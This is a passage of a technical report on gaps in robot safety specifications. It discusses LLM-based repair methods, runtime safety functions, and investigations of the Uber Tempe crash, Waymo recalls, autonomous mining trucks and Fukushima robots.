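4. If it isn't, the software tells the language model which safety rule a skill breaks or which goal the robot can't reach, and the model tries again, up to five times.

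In the cup example, a successful repair gives the robot a new route back to where it came from. The robot can then put the cup on the loading table and wait for someone to fill it.

Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations in four settings: a small factory, a larger version of it, an apartment with laundry to do, and an emergency room that a swarm of robots patrols. They ran the system three times on each violation, and it found a repair that passed the check in 35 of 36 runs (97%). The baseline was the team's earlier method, which uses only formal methods to search for new skills. In the small factory, the baseline took 144 seconds on average and the new system took 92. In the three larger settings, the baseline never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When the researchers let it continue on one of these cases, it ran out of memory after more than five hours.

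The success rate fell to 56% without plain-language descriptions of the model and the controller, and to 72% without feedback from the checking program. The researchers note that they had no standard set of test cases and that the speed comparison may be unfair because the language model ran on faster hardware.

All 12 violations involved things the robot's model could already represent, such as a cup, a cone or a folding table, because a violation is by definition a change in the model's variables that an assumption rules out. In the waste store, the method could respond to a shut door but not to a wet floor.

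The method also takes the requirements as given. Suppose a technician has shut the door to room B, and the language model proposes that the robot push it open. If the specification doesn't require the door to stay shut while someone is working behind it, this repair can pass the check. A missing requirement may therefore do more harm after a repair, because the robot has new ways to act.

### Adding objects and properties to the model

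In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a robot expand its model while it plans. The robot starts with a map of the furniture and a description of its actions in PDDL. If someone asks for a heated chicken burger, the software compares this goal with the model, which contains no burger and no property "chicken". A language model then proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps, either about objects (there is a burger in the fridge), properties (it is chicken) or the effects of actions (this button turns on the light).

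Each hypothesis normally comes with conditions for checking it. For instance, the robot must be holding the burger to check it. The planner assigns an action a cost of 10 if it involves an unchecked hypothesis and 1 once the check has succeeded, which favours plans that check first. If a check fails, the language model proposes another hypothesis and the robot replans.

The researchers compared formal planners with planners based on a language model. Each kind had three versions: one with no additions to the model, one that treated the additions as facts, and one that treated them as uncertain. They tested these in three settings:

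| Setting | Tasks | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | Stack 3–8 blocks, some of which need heating, cleaning or other treatment by machines with unknown effects | Ten random starts for each problem size |
| Simulated houses | Eight tasks, such as taking a transparent bowl to the countertop | Three in each of five houses |
| Real home with a Fetch robot | Five tasks, such as delivering a zero-sugar drink | Three for each task |

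In simulation, planners with no additions to their models consistently failed, because the tasks required things the models lacked. Planners that treated additions as uncertain succeeded more often than those that treated them as facts, and treating them as uncertain also improved results in the real home. A robot that took its guesses as facts might heat the first burger it found, even if it was fish. Checking didn't always prevent this mistake, because the robot sometimes misidentified the fish burger as chicken.

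The real-home trials tested planning more than reliability, because the researchers retried failed movements and reset the scene by hand when, for example, the robot dropped something.

The method's main limitation for safety is that the instruction has to name the missing concepts. Given "chicken burger", the software looks for a burger and for the property "chicken". "Measure the radiation in both rooms" doesn't mention water, technicians or contamination, so nothing prompts the software to propose hypotheses about them. The robot also learns some effects of its actions by trying them. In one task, it pressed a light switch, found that the living-room light was still on, and pressed another. This is reasonable in a living room but could be dangerous at a control panel in a nuclear site.

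*WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses unstated assumptions in instructions. Before the robot acts, a language model lists the assumptions behind the request, and the software checks them against the robot's sensors and outside sources such as smart devices and access records. In the waste store, the instruction "check room B" might rest on the assumption that nobody is inside, and the door's access log could show that the technician is there. The system correctly identified mismatches in ten everyday cases, which is a small test. The method also still depends on the language model listing the relevant assumption.

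### A separate safety function

Engineers can also leave the main controller unverified and add a small, verified safety function that stops the robot when necessary. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. The main controller plans routes with standard software that can make mistakes. The safety function's only requirement is to stop the robot immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

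This specification is much easier to complete than one for the whole inspection, and it covers some things nobody listed. The function stops for anything the laser scanner detects at that distance, so it doesn't need to distinguish a technician from a drum or a pallet.

The team proved two properties. First, whenever the safety program believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. Second, the software that passes speed commands to the wheels sends a speed of zero if the safety program has requested a stop, and otherwise forwards the main controller's commands unchanged.

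Both proofs leave important gaps. The model checker couldn't express explicit time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually." The safety program's own plan also adds the belief that the robot has stopped after issuing the command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. Leveson's criteria are meant to catch this kind of missing feedback. The command software lets the robot drive unless it receives a stop request, so if the safety program crashes before sending one, the robot can keep driving as if its path were clear.

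The 5 cm distance also depends on an unstated limit on speed. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay could use up the whole margin before braking starts.

In simulation, the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its start. The safety function stopped the robot several times, even after the researchers adjusted the route planner to keep it away from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into unexpected positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. They didn't report the number of trials or compare the system with a simpler safeguard. They acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the same job, and they hope to add behaviour that a cut-off can't provide, such as returning to a door.

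The main controller and the safety function shared a laser scanner and a computer in these tests, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate them in a final version. They also warn that stopping isn't always safe, for example near a hazard. In the waste store, the hazard could be a leaking drum.

### Three ways protection can fail

In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot can cause harm even if each of its safeguards works as intended. They use thought experiments and other groups' results to describe three ways this can happen.

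A robot may enforce the wrong constraint. Suppose its rule is to keep its arm clear of a glass pitcher, and someone asks it to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the pitcher's handle. The robot follows the rule but drags the pitcher off the table by the cord. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that worked out safety rules from camera input. The robot had no trouble enforcing correct boundaries, and its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing a boundary.

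A robot may also apply a correct constraint using outdated evidence. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the robot's records may list the cleaning as complete. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping the ban on using the cloth until the robot has checked that this particular cloth is clean or someone with authority lifts the ban. A waste-store robot would need a similar rule for "nobody is in room B", which may have been true only when the patrol began.

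Finally, the robot may act too late. A stop that works with an empty container may spill water from a full one. In one test that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, which tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller allowed for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A robot that needs this slower, gentler stop has to start braking earlier, before a person is too close.

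"Safe non-completion" means that a robot abandons its task without causing harm. This is a useful goal for a robot that meets something unfamiliar, but it needs its own specification. If the waste-store robot gives up its patrol and returns to the dock, operators in the control room still need to know that nobody has measured the radiation in room B.

### What engineers still have to specify

If robots could deal with every gap as they met it, engineers wouldn't need complete specifications. But a runtime method needs a signal that something is wrong, enough time to respond, and a safe response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for each condition they monitor. For skids in the waste store, the list might look like this:

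| What to specify | Possible entry for skids |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The robot stops within 10 cm of its target |
| The signal and how often it updates | Position from the laser scanner, ten times a second |
| The threshold | An error of more than 10 cm |
| The response and its deadline | Slow to a crawl within one second |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The control room decides whether the patrol may resume |

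Each entry could be wrong or incomplete. The paper warns that monitors can fail because they don't cover enough, use old information, have the wrong thresholds, lose their connection or produce too many alerts, so it recommends specifying what happens when a monitor fails.

Time is a serious constraint on the repair methods. INPROVF takes 92 seconds on average, which may be acceptable for a robot standing still with a cup but is too slow for one sliding towards a rack. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues more generally that restrictions on a robot must take effect before recovery becomes impossible.

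A robot's response to a condition its model left out is often the hardest part to specify. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. They say that researchers have done less work on what a robot should do when it can no longer achieve its goal than on how to specify the goal. They also suggest that a robot might eventually update its own verification by running new simulations or tests, but then someone would have to verify the software that does this.

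Runtime methods can still reduce what engineers have to list, as the stopping rule in Safe-ROS does for collisions. To write such a rule, the team only has to recognise collisions as a danger and know when stopping is safe. But the rule does not protect against a harm the team never considered, such as contamination spreading from room B.

### Testing with relevant things left out

In most of these experiments, the robot's model or instructions already included the concept it needed. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey's 2026 doctoral dissertation at Brown University, describes another example. In a simulation, a robot opened a door and began to align a block, and then the door was closed again as part of the experiment. The robot's updated estimates showed that its plan would no longer work, so it reopened the door and finished the job. It could recover because its planner already used "the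 door is open" as a condition.

Quartey proposes a harder kind of test that nobody has yet run. Researchers would deliberately omit relevant objects from the robot's model, hide conditions from it or change its instructions, then measure whether the robot recognises that its model is inadequate. To pass, a robot would have to distinguish between not having observed something and having evidence that it is absent, which basic PDDL planners don't do.

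Researchers could test the waste-store robot by removing people from its model and putting a dummy behind a rack. They would also need runs with nothing missing from the model, because otherwise a robot that stopped at every surprise would get a perfect score. They could omit only things they had thought of, as in the experiments that deleted requirements from finished documents. But the tests would show how the robot responds to an omission, which a review of its specification can't show.

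## Road vehicle failures traced to missing conditions

Accidents on public roads reveal omissions that nobody chose for an experiment. When a vehicle meets a condition and handles it badly, there are three possible explanations:

- The operational design domain (ODD) leaves the condition out, so nobody designed the vehicle for it.
- The ODD includes the condition, but the required behaviour lacks a suitable response to it.
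- The specification contains a suitable response, but the vehicle carries it out badly, for example because it fails to recognise what is in front of it.

A more complete specification wouldn't prevent poor execution, so it matters which explanation is right. Official reports often leave this unclear.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

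The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as following a lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still. It gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk.

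| Seconds before impact | Class | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
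| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, none of which was crossing.

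Uber deliberately delayed braking in emergencies, which it defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It then braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it alerted the operator and slowed the car gradually. The car was following this design when it hit the woman at 39 mph, so an engineer who checked its braking against the design would have found no fault.

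### What the omission contributed

The crash happened within Uber's operational design domain (ODD). The company restricted testing in the area to mapped routes on urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph. It excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed testing at night. The omission was therefore in the required behaviour, which had no general provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

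People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company's operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, in scenarios that included jaywalking, and they told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. An analyst who surveyed the route or interviewed the operators could have found the missing condition.

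The effect of the omission is harder to determine. The NTSB states that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but it also explains that the software could predict a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this crash. Adding a rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere might not have been enough alone, because the rule might not have applied to an object that the software took for a vehicle or a bicycle. The unstable classification and the loss of earlier positions were at least as important as the missing rule.

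After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it and avoided her. That version included several changes, so the simulation doesn't show which of them prevented the collision.

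The braking delay mattered less than it might seem. Suppose the car had started braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency, when it was travelling at 43 mph. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³, the speed lost after t seconds is

½ × 5 × t²

Under the original limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have lost 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph, in 1.2 seconds and still hit her at roughly 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³. With the new limit and the same maximum braking, the car would have lost about 16 mph in the same time and hit her at about 27 mph. These rough figures ignore the gentle slowing that had already begun for a planned turn, but they suggest that removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash.

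Other safeguards could have made up for the missing behaviour. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking switched on, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. In 17, the car avoided her by braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, which gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

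An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. But a television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and it seldom checked the videos that showed whether operators were watching the road.

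The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs. Sorting accidents by probable cause would put this one under distraction, and a reader might never learn about the missing behaviour.

### School buses and a missing priority

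American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a recall notice covering 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software had one rule about stopping for school buses and another about not blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With this method, the software could wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and move the car off to clear the way. The rule about priority vehicles was already in the software but hadn't caused this behaviour before.

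School buses were in the ODD and the software had a response to them, but it lacked a reliable priority between two sensible rules. The dressing robot's requirements about spoken commands conflicted in a similar way. The repair added the priority, so it is reasonable to classify the failure as missing behaviour. Poor execution also contributed, because the rules conflicted only when the software incorrectly determined whether the car was in the way.

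Waymo finished installing the repair on 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions. A week later, the regulator sent Waymo an email that mentioned 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district and asked whether Waymo would stop driving while pupils were travelling to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the repair. The reports cover about two months before the repair and almost a year after it, so they don't show that the repair made things worse. But they do suggest that the missing priority was not the only cause. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin incidents and has not yet determined their probable cause.

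### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for a defect that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes as slowing but not stopping for dangerous water on faster roads. This is the clearest of the recalls, because the car had detected the danger. The road was also within Waymo's approved scope of operation, which is in effect its ODD. Most likely, the requirements didn't include stopping on a fast road, but the notice doesn't rule out that they did and the software failed to meet them.

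Waymo's first remedy was to change the ODD. While it worked on a permanent repair, it used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding. This was quick and didn't require the software to judge the depth of water, but it worked only if Waymo knew about the risk before a car arrived.

A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert. Waymo called the storm unpredicted and said such alerts were only one of its sources, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A passenger told the newspaper that her taxi got stuck in a flooded car park and that, after a Waymo agent reversed it out, it drove into a flooded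 road at normal speed.

By the time of the Atlanta failure, unlike the one in San Antonio, Waymo had tried to exclude high-risk flood conditions from the ODD, but its controls didn't detect them in time. The controls may also have omitted some kinds of flood altogether. Waymo didn't answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to water from another source, such as a burst main, which wouldn't appear in a weather forecast.

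### Closed lanes and police signals

On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), attributes such events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" not recognising that they were in a construction zone.

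The "and/or" covers two kinds of failure. If a car recognised the construction zone but gave more weight to avoiding another hazard, its required behaviour had the wrong priority. If it never recognised the zone, the required behaviour may have been adequate and the perception poor. According to the notice, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. For the Bay Area, the notice leaves both possibilities open.

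Waymo's repair addressed both. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The repair did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the hard shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then withdrew them from freeways nationwide. As with the floods, Waymo narrowed the ODD while it looked for a permanent repair.

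Waymo said the closed-lane failures arose in unusual circumstances, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Eleven incidents in less than six weeks show how often a large fleet can encounter an unusual condition, as in the example of the fifty warehouse robots.

A second recall on the same day concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Some cars had failed to stay stopped when an officer signalled them to. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to disregard the normal rules. A specification that covers traffic lights and hand signals separately is incomplete if it doesn't specify which to obey when they conflict. It isn't clear whether Waymo's software lacked that rule or misread the signals. The company had already updated the software when it filed the recall.

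### Limits of accident reports as evidence

Recall notices describe what vehicles did but reveal little about the vehicles' specifications. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty in its notices about school buses, floods and construction zones. None of these notices quotes the ODD or the required behaviour, so the classifications above rely on the descriptions of the defects and repairs. The recalls also come from one company and may not be typical of the industry.

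Uber was already training its operators to watch for jaywalkers before the Tempe crash, which is evidence that it should have expected them. That evidence doesn't depend on hindsight, which can make an omission look more obvious than it was. Before the crash, jaywalking might have been only one of hundreds of possible conditions for an engineer to consider. There is no comparable evidence in the flood recall about what Waymo's engineers had considered beforehand.

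Near misses rarely reach the public record. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents while its software was driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. None involved hitting a pedestrian, so the records did not reveal the problem with jaywalkers, even though operators routinely encountered jaywalkers. Waymo found its first known school-bus event through its own monitoring, and police issued no citation for it. A company that looks for near misses in its own data can find an omission well before an outside investigator does.

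Recalls are also weak evidence of how often vehicles handle unexpected conditions well. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The specification could still have serious gaps, because a car can avoid most collisions while lacking a rule for a particular situation.

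A statement that the design "did not consider" something can hide a perception failure, as the Tempe report shows. Investigators could often tell a missing condition from a perception failure by replaying the recorded data in a simulator and entering the correct classification by hand. If the simulated car still drove on, the required behaviour would be missing or wrong, whereas if it stopped, the original failure would lie in perception.

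## Failures in factories, mines, nuclear sites and space

The owner of a factory or mine can fence machines in, decide who enters and repair the roads, which a driverless taxi company can't do on public streets. Such a place should therefore be easier to describe completely. But any remaining gaps in the specification are more serious when robots repeat the same job thousands of times a day, as they may in factories and mines, or work where nobody can reach them, as they may at nuclear sites or on Mars.

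### Rare conditions in repetitive work

Suppose a factory robot has no response to two parts sticking together, which happens once in 100,000 cycles on average. If the cycles are independent, the chance that it has happened at least once after n cycles is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is 1/100,000. At 2,000 cycles a day, one robot completes 100,000 cycles in 50 days, and a fleet of 100 completes them in half a day.

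| Cycles completed | Chance that the situation has come up | Time for one robot | Time for a fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18% | 10 days | A tenth of a day |
| 100,000 | 63% | 50 days | Half a day |
| 300,000 | 95% | 150 days | A day and a half |

A ten-day trial with one robot would therefore have an 82% chance of missing the situation, and the fleet would then meet it about twice a day.

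Real conditions are often less regular than this. Rain reaches every truck in a mine at about the same time, so a large fleet encounters its first wet road no sooner than a small one, but with many trucks at once. Wear can also make a fault more likely with each cycle.

### Work outside the production cycle

A model of the production cycle might cover picking up a part, placing it and returning for the next, but it can easily leave out the technician who teaches the robot a new position or reaches in to free a jammed part. Safety specialists often say that many robot injuries happen during setup, maintenance and fault clearing. This is plausible because a fence keeps people away from the robot during production, but they have to go inside it for these jobs.

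In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) searched 91,957 American mining reports of injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 that seemed to involve automation, though some turned out to be unrelated. None concerned automated mining machines. The equipment included palletisers, doors and conveyors. In most cases somebody had switched between manual and automatic operation by accident or without knowing which mode was engaged, which fits Leveson's warning about changes of operating mode. Only six reports mentioned robots, too few to show what share of robot injuries happen during maintenance.

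Driverless haul trucks show a different pattern. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also examined 53 truck incidents that mines reported to Western Australia's regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. Eighteen were collisions or near misses in which a vehicle with a driver got in a driverless truck's way, and ten were slides on wet roads. Only a handful happened while people were calibrating, recovering or manually driving a truck, so most incidents arose in ordinary haulage. However, the counts aren't adjusted for the hours spent on each activity, and recovery can put people on foot beside a truck.

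Risk assessments can add these tasks to the description. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, reviewed an earlier edition, which sets out basic hazards and requirements for reducing them. They found no standard that was both specific to mobile robots and suitable for many kinds of workplace. An American standard, R15.08, does cover industrial mobile robots, with separate parts for manufacturers, installers and the companies that use the robots.

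Belzile and colleagues propose a method for construction sites that covers a robot's whole life, including commissioning, troubleshooting and servicing. Assessors collect information through questionnaires, interviews and site visits. They then rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, how likely the event is, and whether people could avoid it. After adding a safeguard, they repeat the assessment, because the safeguard may create a new hazard. In the waste store, the method might lead assessors to consider the technician who changes the robot's battery. The researchers' case study covered only one robot on one site.

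### When stopping is unsafe

Many robots stop when something unexpected happens. The stop needs a specification too, because a stopped machine may start again.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss at an open-pit mine in December 2019. A communications trailer failed, and two driverless trucks stopped because the control system was keeping a safety zone around nearby vehicles that had lost their connections. Staff wrongly assumed that the trucks had lost their connections too and couldn't resume, so they sent two operators to drive them away manually. When staff deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, the safety zone disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns and drove forward just as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

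The trucks were in "exception" mode, from which they could resume by themselves. They should have been suspended before anyone approached. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators didn't notice them. The trucks couldn't detect a person about to climb aboard, so nothing in the control system prevented them from moving. The trailer's failure set off the event, but the trucks and their control system then behaved as designed. STPA was developed to find dangers of this kind. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also recommended robust communication networks and asked mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control.

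Braking can itself make a vehicle lose control. In February 2016, a driverless truck slid on a recently watered road, corrected its path for about 45 metres and then left its lane again. It braked heavily, slid another 20 metres and ended up about four metres outside the lane. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, trucks stopped at once whenever they lost the network, which often carried them out of their lanes.

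In other places, a robot can stop safely but nobody can retrieve it. A robot that breaks down in a damaged reactor may block the route for the next one, and nobody can physically repair a helicopter on Mars.

### Haul trucks on wet roads

Driverless trucks in these mines have faced a hazard similar to the wet floor in the waste store. In July 2017, an empty driverless truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It slowed to 9 km/h within its lane, then left its programmed path. Leaving the path triggered harder braking, and the truck slid into an earth bank. The initial investigation found that the ramp had too much water on it, and an engineering analysis found that the truck had "operated as designed". In May 2018, another truck slid from a wet surface onto a dry one, spun about 90 degrees and rolled over.

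Human drivers had little need for a written rule about wet roads because they noticed the rain, slowed down and warned each other. A study of the Jimblebar mine, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, found that driverless trucks couldn't "see" wet roads. The trucks relied on traction controls and on people setting lower speed limits for the affected areas. The mine therefore had controls for wet roads, but automation had removed the drivers who used to notice them first. Slides on wet roads made up 27% of the driverless truck incidents at the site.

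The new arrangement depends on staff in the pit telling the control room about road conditions. One controller told researchers that controllers each looked after 25 trucks on average, and mines increasingly put their controllers in distant cities. The control room may therefore set a speed limit too late, even if everyone knows the rule.

On 16 March 2019, an empty truck at Jimblebar slid out of its lane in heavy rain and collided with a loaded one. No workers were present. According to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*, the trucks were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h. The state's code of practice for autonomous mining had only a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather and no specific guidance on heavy rain, so each mine had to decide when rain was heavy enough to stop work.

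The regulator ordered the site to keep adequate controls in place while it investigated and reviewed the system of work. It also stressed that operators must verify local conditions, Fully Loaded reported. This requirement restores the missing observation but relies on people, rather than a sensor on the truck, to make it. Eleven months later, a driverless truck at a Western Australian mine rear-ended another on a ramp after rain.

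Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is unknown whether driverless trucks slide more often than trucks with drivers, although the Jimblebar study described the ways driverless trucks lost traction as "novel and more frequent". *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed 998 haul truck incidents at one Western Australian mine. The most common hazard for trucks with drivers was the driver's awareness, whereas for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects on it.

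### Robots stuck at Fukushima

Cables and debris have stopped several robots at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, where engineers had expected radiation to threaten them. On 20 October 2011, a tracked robot called Quince reached the top floor of the Unit 2 reactor building. Its communication cable was damaged on the way back, leaving it stuck on the third floor. Quince needed the cable because it couldn't receive radio signals inside the building. Its successors had a fully automatic device for winding the cable, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Asama (2024) recommends combining wired and wireless communication and installing wireless equipment on site.

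In February 2017, the plant's operator, TEPCO, sent a crawling robot along a rail inside Unit 2's containment vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a robot sent in earlier to clear the rail had failed after radiation damaged one of its cameras. The day before the crawler went in, TEPCO (2017) warned that it might not get past the remaining deposits, whose condition was uncertain. Staff planned to pull it back by its cable if it got stuck. The next day the left crawler belt stopped moving, and TEPCO (2017) reported that the cable had been cut.

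TEPCO had listed the deposits, so they weren't an omission in the usual sense. But it didn't know whether the robot could cross them, and a longer list wouldn't have resolved this. If nobody can survey a site, engineers may have to send in a robot to learn the conditions they needed to know when they designed it. The recovery plan was as uncertain as the mission plan because both depended on the same deposits.

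A snag at Unit 1 in February 2024 is a clearer example of an omission. As staff fed out the cable of a snake-like robot, it wrapped around a bracket inside the sealed container that housed the robot. TEPCO's *Unit 1 Primary Containment Vessel Internal Investigation (Non-submerged area)* (2024) reports that this had never happened in tests on a mock-up. It adds that the cable becomes more likely to stray from its usual route each time it is fed out. A short series of tests could therefore miss a fault that becomes likely with repeated use.

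TEPCO rewound the cable, assigned extra staff to watch only the camera images, and clarified when to halt and how to free the cable. It also fitted a panel that keeps the cable away from the bracket. The panel is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the cable moves in a way no one predicted.

At Unit 2, a telescopic device for collecting melted fuel lost the pictures from two cameras. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2025) attributes this to electric charge that radiation had built up on the cameras' circuit boards. The manufacturer confirmed that cameras of this type sometimes wouldn't restart after being switched off in high radiation. Switching them off, normally a cautious choice, could therefore end the work. TEPCO decided to keep the cameras on throughout, and both retrieval attempts succeeded. The manufacturer later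 improved the start-up sequence.

TEPCO then tested the cameras on a separate robotic arm. Under conditions harsher than those on site, it couldn't always confirm the radiation resistance stated in the manufacturer's specifications. A figure on a data sheet is an environment assumption, and it may not cover every use of the part.

### Routine radiation surveys

Surveys of working nuclear facilities are dangerous and repetitive. *Radiation Surveys in Active Nuclear Facilities with Heterogeneous Collaborative Mobile Robots* (Pryor, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of robots meant to survey a facility every night without human help. Small robots map the rooms, a wheeled robot surveys the floor, and a four-legged robot with an arm wipes surfaces and moves obstacles.

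The project's requirements include two things that the waste-store team overlooked. The robots must cope with people, even though surveys would ideally take place at night when the rooms are empty. The wheeled robot also carries its detector in front and avoids floor it hasn't yet surveyed, so that it doesn't spread contamination. The small mapping robots get less protection. They go first into places that may be contaminated, and the team makes them cheap enough to discard, but this doesn't prevent one from carrying contamination to the next room.

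The team found another gap when it drew storyboards of a full survey. The four-legged robot can move a chair out of its way, but nobody had decided where it should put the chair. It could have left the chair in front of an emergency exit and still met the requirement to clear the path. The project is still under development, so it has no record of failures in routine use.

An inspector could also look for such gaps by questioning the robot's software. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses the example of a rover in a nuclear waste store. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain point, the software tries out the instruction to go there without moving the rover and reports which rule prevents the move. The inspector could test a whole set of safety rules this way before the rover enters the store.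 The design had not yet been built, and its answers could cover only what the rover's software represents.

### Ingenuity's last flight

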